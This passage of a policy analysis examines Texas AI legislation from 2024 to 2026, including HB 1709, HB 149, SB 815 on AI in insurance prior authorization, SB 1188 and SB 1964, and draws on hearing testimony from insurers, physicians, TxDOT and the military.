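Capriglione released a draft of his general AI bill on October 28, 2024, four weeks after the second hearing. Covington's *Texas Legislature to Consider Sweeping AI Legislation in 2025* (2024) described it as modeled on Colorado's law and the European Union's AI Act. Capriglione filed the bill in December as HB 1709.

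*Texas House Bill HB1709* (Texas Legislature, 2025) combined most of BSA's list with much of Scherer's. Developers of high-risk systems would have had to give deployers a written report on limitations, training data and risks of discrimination. Deployers would have had to assess the systems' impact every year and use reasonable care to prevent discrimination they could reasonably foresee. Consumers would have received notice of the factors behind a decision and, in some cases, an explanation and an appeal.

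The bill might still have given the Dallas applicant nothing. It listed employment among the decisions it covered, and Parker, in *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act and Its Potential Impact on Employers*, treated employers as deployers. But the bill defined a "consumer" as someone acting in an individual or household context, not an employment one. A court could have concluded that job applicants had no right to notice, although that reading would have left the reference to employment with little purpose. The right to appeal covered only harm to "health, safety, or fundamental rights", which may not include losing a chance at a job. The bill also applied only if the software's score counted for more than any other factor, so an employer that gave the score 40 percent of the weight and an interview 60 percent would have been exempt.

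Industry critics also objected to the bill's drafting. Abbate (2025), in *Testimony of Bethany Abbate on Behalf of the Software Information Industry Association*, called "high-risk AI" and "substantial factor" ambiguous and warned that an exception for human oversight could create loopholes. She also said the bill did not clearly divide duties among developers, deployers and distributors. The applicant's case suggests that she was right about the definitions, though clearer ones could just as easily have strengthened the bill as weakened it.

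In March 2025 Capriglione filed a replacement, HB 149. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 22, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The table compares HB 1709 with the enacted text in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025).

| | HB 1709, as filed | HB 149, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care against foreseeable risks | Ban on AI developed or deployed with intent to discriminate unlawfully |
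| Routine duties of private companies | Risk reports, risk policies, yearly impact assessments | None of these |
| Who must disclose the use of AI | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems that interact with consumers | Government agencies and health care providers |
| Explanation and appeal | For some decisions | None |
| Time to fix a violation | 30 days | 60 days |
| Penalty for a curable violation left unfixed | $50,000 to $100,000, or more for prohibited uses | $10,000 to $12,000 |
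| Penalty for an incurable violation | $80,000 to $200,000 | $80,000 to $200,000 |
| Small businesses | Exempt | Covered |

HB 149 gives the applicant almost nothing new. The employer did not intend to discriminate, and under the statute a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to prove intent. The pass rates could still support other evidence, such as an email in which a manager says he chose the software because it screened out women. Even then, only the attorney general can sue under the chapter. The applicant keeps her claims under older employment law but still has no right to the information she would need to bring them.

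The chapter lets the attorney general ask a company about its training data, performance measures and known limitations, but only after receiving a complaint through an online form for consumers. If the company fixes the problem within 60 days, documents the fix and changes its policies, the case ends. The attorney general does not have to publish the notice of violation, so the public may never hear of violations that companies correct.

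Companies also have a defense if they discover a violation through their own testing, feedback from someone else, or an internal review while following a recognized risk framework. These defenses would suit a law about accidents better than a ban on intentional discrimination, because a company that set out to discriminate would already know it was doing so. They could still protect a company from the acts of a single employee.

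The case for the bill has the same mismatch. According to the Senate Research Center's analysis, witnesses before the select committee and another House committee described AI systems that "may inadvertently" compromise privacy or perpetuate bias, but the intent test does not cover inadvertent bias. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) lists that test among the features intended to make the law friendlier to innovation than other states' laws.

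HB 149 also created a sandbox, a program that lets companies test AI for up to 36 months while the state waives certain laws, including licensing requirements. According to the Senate analysis, participants report every quarter, and the state cannot waive HB 149's own bans, such as its ban on intentional discrimination. Since HB 149 imposes few duties, the sandbox is mainly useful to companies that want relief from other laws.

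The narrower bill won some industry support. In comments compiled by the Texas House of Representatives in March 2025, the Insights Association, which represents market researchers, called it "sensible" and "measured". BSA asked how its bans would affect companies that supply software to others. Two months later, The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025) reported that critics still feared legal uncertainty and less innovation, while David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation defended the bill for drawing clear boundaries. HB 149 is a poor result for the advocates. It places no general duty on private employers, lenders and landlords to notify, explain or audit, and it does not protect outside testers. Its ban on social scoring, one of Welch's concerns, applies only to government.

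### How much data a company may collect

Brookman considered privacy part of the same problem, because a company that knows more about its customers can use AI to charge each of them a different price. He called for data minimization, a rule that a company may collect only the data it needs for security or to provide the service a person requested. Texas's 2023 privacy law, which Capriglione wrote, has a weaker version that limits collection to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes the company discloses. A company can therefore collect more by disclosing broader purposes.

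Welch pointed out that leaving privacy to the market could limit it to people who can afford services that don't track them. A minimization rule would address this better than a right to opt out because it would also protect people who never read the privacy settings.

Under the enacted text of HB 149, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), a person does not consent to the commercial capture of biometric identifiers, such as face geometry, just because someone else put their photograph online. But the act exempts the training of AI models from the state's biometric law unless someone uses the system to identify a particular individual. A developer can therefore train on Texans' faces without the notice and consent that the biometric law otherwise requires.

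### Would state rules drive companies away?

The most organized opposition to Capriglione's original draft came from free-market groups. In *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*, a letter published by the think tank R Street Institute, 24 signatories predicted that compliance costs would drive investment out of Texas and favor large companies over small ones. They preferred Utah's lighter law. Americans for Prosperity (2025) pointed to Stargate, a data center venture whose first announced project was in Texas, as an example of what the state could lose.

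The letter gives no figures, and Colorado's law, its main cautionary example, had not yet taken effect. The argument is also weaker for hiring rules than for rules on building AI. HB 1709 covered companies that did business in Texas, wherever they were based, so a developer could not have avoided it by moving to Utah. A data center's location depends more on land and electricity than on what an employer must tell job applicants. A more plausible drawback is that some vendors would have stopped selling high-risk products in Texas.

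The filed bill exempted small businesses as the federal government defines them, although Fortune (2025) reported that it would bind developers of any size. The coalition's complaint about open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, was stronger than the concern for small companies. To qualify for an exemption, open-source developers had to take reasonable steps to ensure that nobody could put the system to a high-risk use without substantial changes. That is very hard for a general-purpose model, since any user can ask one to rank résumés.

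Soto's preference for one national standard is a different objection to state rules. HB 149 follows the same reasoning within Texas by overriding city and county rules on AI, so Dallas could not adopt Scherer's notice requirement on its own. When Abbott signed the bill, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which would have given companies uniformity without the federal framework Soto had asked for. Abbott wrote that if federal law did prohibit enforcement, state agencies should act to protect federal funding. Nine days after the signing, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

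In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the task force probably has less reason to challenge Texas's HB 149 than Colorado's law, because HB 149 does not require companies to guard against unintended discrimination.

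## Health care, finance, transport and government: are existing overseers enough?

Insurers, physicians and stockbrokers had regulators long before Texas had a general AI law. At the October 1 hearing, the health insurers' trade association told the committee that the industry's regulator could already deal with AI, and a physician said clinical experts should oversee AI in medicine. The committee heard little from regulators. Its witness list for that day includes the State Securities Board but not the Texas Medical Board or the Texas Department of Insurance. Insurance commissioner Cassie Brown had testified on AI five weeks earlier, but to a Senate committee, according to that committee's witness list.

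The best account of the health panel is *House AI & Emerging Technologies Interim Hearing 10-1-24* (2024), by the Texas Association of Health Plans, which represents insurers. It covers all five witnesses, including one who criticized an insurer by name. Michael Grimes's shorter account for the state's emergency physicians, in *Texas Legislative Update* (2024), reports the same main concerns.

### The insurers' case

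Prior authorization is an insurer's advance approval of a treatment. Many doctors still fax their requests, and the insurer's staff copy the details by hand. Jamie Dudensing, the association's chief executive, told the committee that AI could take over much of this work and approve some requests immediately, but that a denial would still need a physician.

In written testimony, the Texas Association of Health Plans (2024) argued that the Department of Insurance "already possesses the authority needed" to oversee AI. Under existing law, only a Texas doctor could decide that care was not medically necessary, and the insurer first had to offer the patient's physician a conversation with a doctor in the same or a similar specialty. The association wanted any general AI law to leave regulation of insurers to the insurance commissioner. It offered a Connecticut bill as a model, although that bill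 had died in May.

All the figures come from the insurers. One plan used AI to read faxed requests and saved a business day on a process that typically takes one to three. Plans not named in the testimony reported 25% faster responses when AI pulled records directly from a clinic's system. Two days after the hearing, *TAHP Enters the Chat on AI* (Maize, 2024) gave this figure as "up to 25%" and added that AI could make approvals up to 1,400 times faster. The Texas Association of Health Plans (2025) later testified that the 1,400 figure came from a single health plan.

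The two speeds could both be correct if the second counts only requests that software approves by itself. Patients whose requests go to a doctor would then gain much less. The figures don't show how often the software was wrong or whether denials became more common.

### Physicians and hospitals

Ezequiel Silva, a San Antonio radiologist, spoke for the Texas Medical Association. He described Aidoc, a program that analyzes scans during care and alerts clinicians to possible diagnoses, and said radiologists regularly test such tools on their own patients. He also said humans and AI do better together than either does alone. That is true of some tasks, but Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

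The association gave its fuller statement at the Senate hearing on August 27, 2024, not to the select committee. Silva told senators that physicians should use their training and experience to check AI's suggestions. According to West's *Texas Senate Committee Evaluates Potential AI Legislation*, the association's policy is that AI "should not be used to replace physician reasoning and knowledge".

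At the House hearing, Silva said physicians should share liability with the technology they use. He also asked whether a doctor could be liable for missing a diagnosis after choosing not to use an available program. In written testimony, insurers asked lawmakers to hold AI vendors responsible for their own violations, since an insurer often cannot see how a vendor's product works.

Nicole Lusardi of the Texas Hospital Association said some of its members can buy advanced tools while others struggle to afford basic technology. She worried that small and rural hospitals would fall behind, although AI could help them provide care they don't offer now. She accepted that AI could help with prior authorization but said UnitedHealthcare's use of it had hurt patients.

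Whether a hospital can use these models reliably depends partly on what it can afford. Caroline Chung of the MD Anderson Cancer Center said her hospital had tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developers had built it with data from patients with normal immune systems, and it was inaccurate for cancer patients. Another model, meant to detect COVID in adults' lungs, failed on children's. Chung added that a model's performance can change as the data it receives changes, so hospitals need to keep checking. A large cancer center has the staff for this, but a rural hospital that can barely afford the software probably doesn't. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, which Silva said about 950 such programs had, does not show that a program works on a particular hospital's patients.

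### One request for a knee scan

Suppose a doctor asks an insurer to approve an MRI of a patient's knee. The insurer covers the scan only after six weeks of physical therapy. The patient has completed all six, but the clinic's fax shows only four because a page is missing.

Under the insurers' approach, software reads the fax. It could have approved the scan at once if the file had been complete. Because the file seems inadequate, the software passes it to a Texas doctor, who must offer to talk with the patient's doctor before refusing the scan. That conversation would probably reveal the missing page, if the patient's doctor has time for it. Otherwise, the outcome depends on whether the insurer's doctor reads the file or just accepts the software's summary.

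In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected claims in batches after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The claims were for care that patients had already received, and the software was simpler than current AI, but the case shows that doctors can sign denials without reading the patient's file.

The medical association wanted software to do clerical work and a qualified person to make any denial. Under a strict version of that rule, the software would not tell the reviewer that a faxed request had failed to meet the criteria. But if the software approves every request that meets the criteria, the reviewer knows that any request sent for review did not. The only way to hide this is to also send the reviewer some requests that the software would have approved, which would delay those patients' care.

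### SB 815 and the power to inspect

Senator Charles Schwertner's SB 815 brought the dispute to the Legislature in 2025. Silva testified for the bill and Dudensing against it, according to the Senate committee's witness list. The hospital association registered in favor, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas registered against, and the Department of Insurance took no side. Dudensing agreed that no plan should rely solely on AI for a denial but warned that further prohibitions could hold back useful tools.

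The main restriction changed twice. The first version appears in an analysis by the Texas Public Policy Foundation, the second in *S.B. No. 815* (2025), and the last in the act the Texas Legislature passed.

| Version | Limit on software when an insurer denies care | Effect on the knee scan |
|---|---|---|
| As filed, January 2025 | It may not be the "sole basis" | Software may recommend a denial if a doctor decides |
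| Senate committee, March 2025 | It may not suggest, recommend or assist in any way | The reviewer may not use a recommendation, and must share the ordering doctor's specialty or a similar one |
| As enacted | It may not make the denial, "wholly or partly" | Unclear whether software may recommend a denial |

A patient could argue that a doctor who adopts the software's recommendation has let it "partly" make the decision. The insurer could reply that the act defines an automated decision system as one that can "make, suggest, or recommend" decisions but restricts only making them. It could also point out that legislators had removed a ban on suggestions. The drafting history favors the insurer, but "partly" has to cover something more than a denial by software alone. Blake Hutson's *AI in Health Care* (2026), a presentation for the insurers' association, describes the act as a ban on "AI-only"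 denials, which fits the bill as filed better than the act.

SB 815 also lets the insurance commissioner audit and inspect an insurer's use of these systems at any time. The insurers had said that the department needed no new authority, while Schwertner, in the Senate Research Center's analysis, said it lacked "clear authority to monitor and enforce compliance". They were partly talking about different powers, since Texas already prohibited denials without a doctor, but a prohibition doesn't necessarily let a regulator examine the software. Dudensing had quoted the department as saying it knew of no plans that used AI to deny claims, which is weak reassurance if the department had no clear power to check.

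The knee patient may benefit most from a smaller change. A denial notice must now describe the insurer's screening criteria and give their source, where the old law required only one of the two. A patient who reads that the insurer requires six weeks of therapy can point out that she did six. She still won't learn whether AI was involved, because legislators dropped the committee's proposal to require that disclosure.

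Two senators opposed the bill in committee, but the full Senate passed it 30 to 0 and the House 116 to 13. It covers health plans issued or renewed on or after January 1, 2026. Many Texans with coverage through work probably get no protection from it, because their employers pay medical claims themselves and federal law largely exempts such employers from state insurance rules. The bill also does not govern traditional Medicare, where the federal government is using AI to flag wasteful or inappropriate services in six states, including Texas.

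### What a doctor must tell a patient

Representative Jeff Leach asked Silva whether patients could stay "off the grid" if they didn't want AI systems to use their data. Silva personally opposed secondary uses of patient information without consent, but he knew of no formal way to opt out of the programs he had described.

Since September 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* has let clinicians use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations if they stay within the scope of their license and review the records that AI creates. They must tell patients that they use it, but the bill gives patients no right to opt out. Civil penalties run up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one. The House vote was 86 to 49, much closer than on SB 815, but AI takes up only one section of the bill, which also regulates how medical records show a patient's sex.

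The act follows the medical association's principle that AI should assist a doctor who remains responsible, but it does not address the failure Chung described. A doctor could disclose the use of the sepsis model, review its output and comply with the act even if no one had tested the model on cancer patients. The act also doesn't resolve Silva's questions about liability.

### The August 2026 hearing

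On August 20, 2026, the House Public Health Committee took up AI in health care. Lusardi and Silva testified again, according to the witness list, and Hutson replaced Dudensing for the insurers.

The insurers' position on their own AI had hardly changed. Hutson told the committee not to duplicate regulation and to concentrate on high-risk decisions, as Dudensing had in 2024. He repeated the claims of 25% faster responses and one business day saved, and added that software automatically approves about 80% of requests when the documentation is sufficient. This time he also cited HB 149, which he said leaves the Department of Insurance as the sole regulator of AI in insurance.

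The insurers, however, wanted more regulation of hospitals' AI. Hutson asked the Legislature to require disclosure when AI influences a medical bill and to give the insurance commissioner power to audit hospitals' billing software, "mirroring SB 815". His association had opposed SB 815 eighteen months earlier. He wanted these rules for software that listens to a medical visit, drafts the notes and may suggest billing codes. If the software records more diagnoses, the patient looks sicker and the hospital can charge more.

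His most detailed example was anemia after childbirth. At hospitals where AI use grew fastest, the share of maternity patients with that diagnosis code rose from 4% to 12.3% between 2022 and 2025. At other hospitals it rose from 7.9% to 8.2%. Transfusion rates stayed flat, which suggests that patients had not become much sicker. The fast adopters started at about half the rate of the others, so some of the increase may be diagnoses that their doctors had previously failed to record. But catching up would not explain why they ended well above the other hospitals. The analysis came from the Blue Cross Blue Shield system, whose insurers pay such bills, so an independent audit would be useful.

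The physicians had already moved from stating general principles in 2024 to supporting a specific restriction in 2025. The 2026 witness list does not record Silva or Lusardi as for or against anything, because the committee was studying a subject and not a bill. Faster processing has not ended the wider argument over prior authorization. *Texas lawmakers push to reform health insurance approvals* (Draeger-Mazer, 2026) reported on December 2 that doctors still say prior authorization delays care and that legislators are considering changes.

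### Finance, broadcasting and transport

Outside the House video, little survives of the testimony on finance and broadcasting beyond the names of the witnesses, who were Travis Iles of the State Securities Board, Shawn Main of Vantage Bank and the Texas Bankers Association, and Paul Watler of the Texas Association of Broadcasters. The same is true of Ben Bhatti's testimony on transportation for Optym, a freight software company.

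Anh Selissen, chief information officer of the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT), told the committee that one AI program had cut invoice processing from three weeks to 27 seconds, according to Government Technology's *TxDOT CIO Shares Department’s AI Successes Before House Committee*. She said another program, which detects road incidents, had sped up emergency response and reduced secondary crashes, those that result from an earlier one, by 29%. About 300 employees were trying Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the department planned a chatbot for public inquiries and a program to interpret and complete crash reports.

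The crash figure matters most, but nobody can tell how much of the drop was due to AI without knowing the period and the roads covered and having a comparison group. The invoice figure probably compares a process that included waiting time with the computer's working time. Selissen also said that every technology project goes through a risk review, which covers the data the system uses and the other systems it must connect to. TxDOT, which was largely overseeing itself at that point, based its approach on guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

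### Soldiers and state agencies

Lieutenant General Richard Coffman, deputy commander of Army Futures Command, testified in April that the military first used AI 40 years earlier, for missile targeting. The military now uses it to combine views from the air and the ground to locate an enemy. Software that recognizes people, animals and buildings in images helps soldiers judge whether the rules of war allow an attack. Coffman expected that in 20 years AI would predict supply needs, so that an ammunition plant could raise production before demand rose.

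Coffman insisted that military AI should never be fully autonomous. The select committee's report describes his position in two ways that are not equivalent. One has AI working "strictly within human-defined guidelines", and the other has a person making or reviewing the final decision. A weapon that chose its own targets inside an area marked out by a commander would meet the first standard but not the second. Defense Department policy is closer to the first, since it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but not a person's approval of each attack. A state legislature controls neither military weapons nor Defense Department policy, so it can more easily use Coffman's advice that people should keep monitoring AI and adjust how far they trust it, which also applies to a hospital or a highway department.

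Apart from TxDOT and Lieutenant Steven Stone's account of police work, the committee heard little about how Texas agencies use AI. It left the wider review to the AI Advisory Council, which collected agencies' inventories of their automated systems and considered whether the state needed an ethics code.

In 2025 the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* made both permanent. The Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, must write an ethics code and minimum standards that follow NIST's framework. State agencies and local governments must adopt them. State agencies must also list their AI systems. The strictest duties apply to "heightened scrutiny" systems, which are specifically intended to decide a person's access to a government service or to be a controlling factor in that decision. The agency or its vendor must assess such a system for unlawful discrimination and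 other risks.

A controlling factor includes anything "capable of altering the outcome". If an agency's software scores applications for a state benefit and the score can change the result, the duties apply even when an employee approves or rejects each application. This rule is stronger than the one in HB 1709, Capriglione's abandoned bill for private companies, which would have exempted a score that counted for less than another factor. The applicant would see a notice that the agency uses AI, could complain through the attorney general's website and could ask for an explanation. She could not read the risk assessment, because the act makes it confidential.

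Most of what Selissen described would not be subject to the strictest duties, because processing an invoice or detecting a crash doesn't decide anyone's access to a service. TxDOT would still have to list both systems, and its planned chatbot would have to identify itself unless it was obviously a chatbot. A job applicant at TxDOT would probably get no more protection than an applicant to a private company, since a job is not a government service.

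Enforcement is slow. A vendor that breaks the rules gets 30 days to fix the problem after a first notice and 30 more after a second before the agency may void the contract. The attorney general can seek a court order against an agency but not a fine. Much will therefore depend on the Department of Information Resources. Texas Policy Research reported that the department would need ten new employees to write the standards, train officials, run a testing program and handle complaints from across the state.
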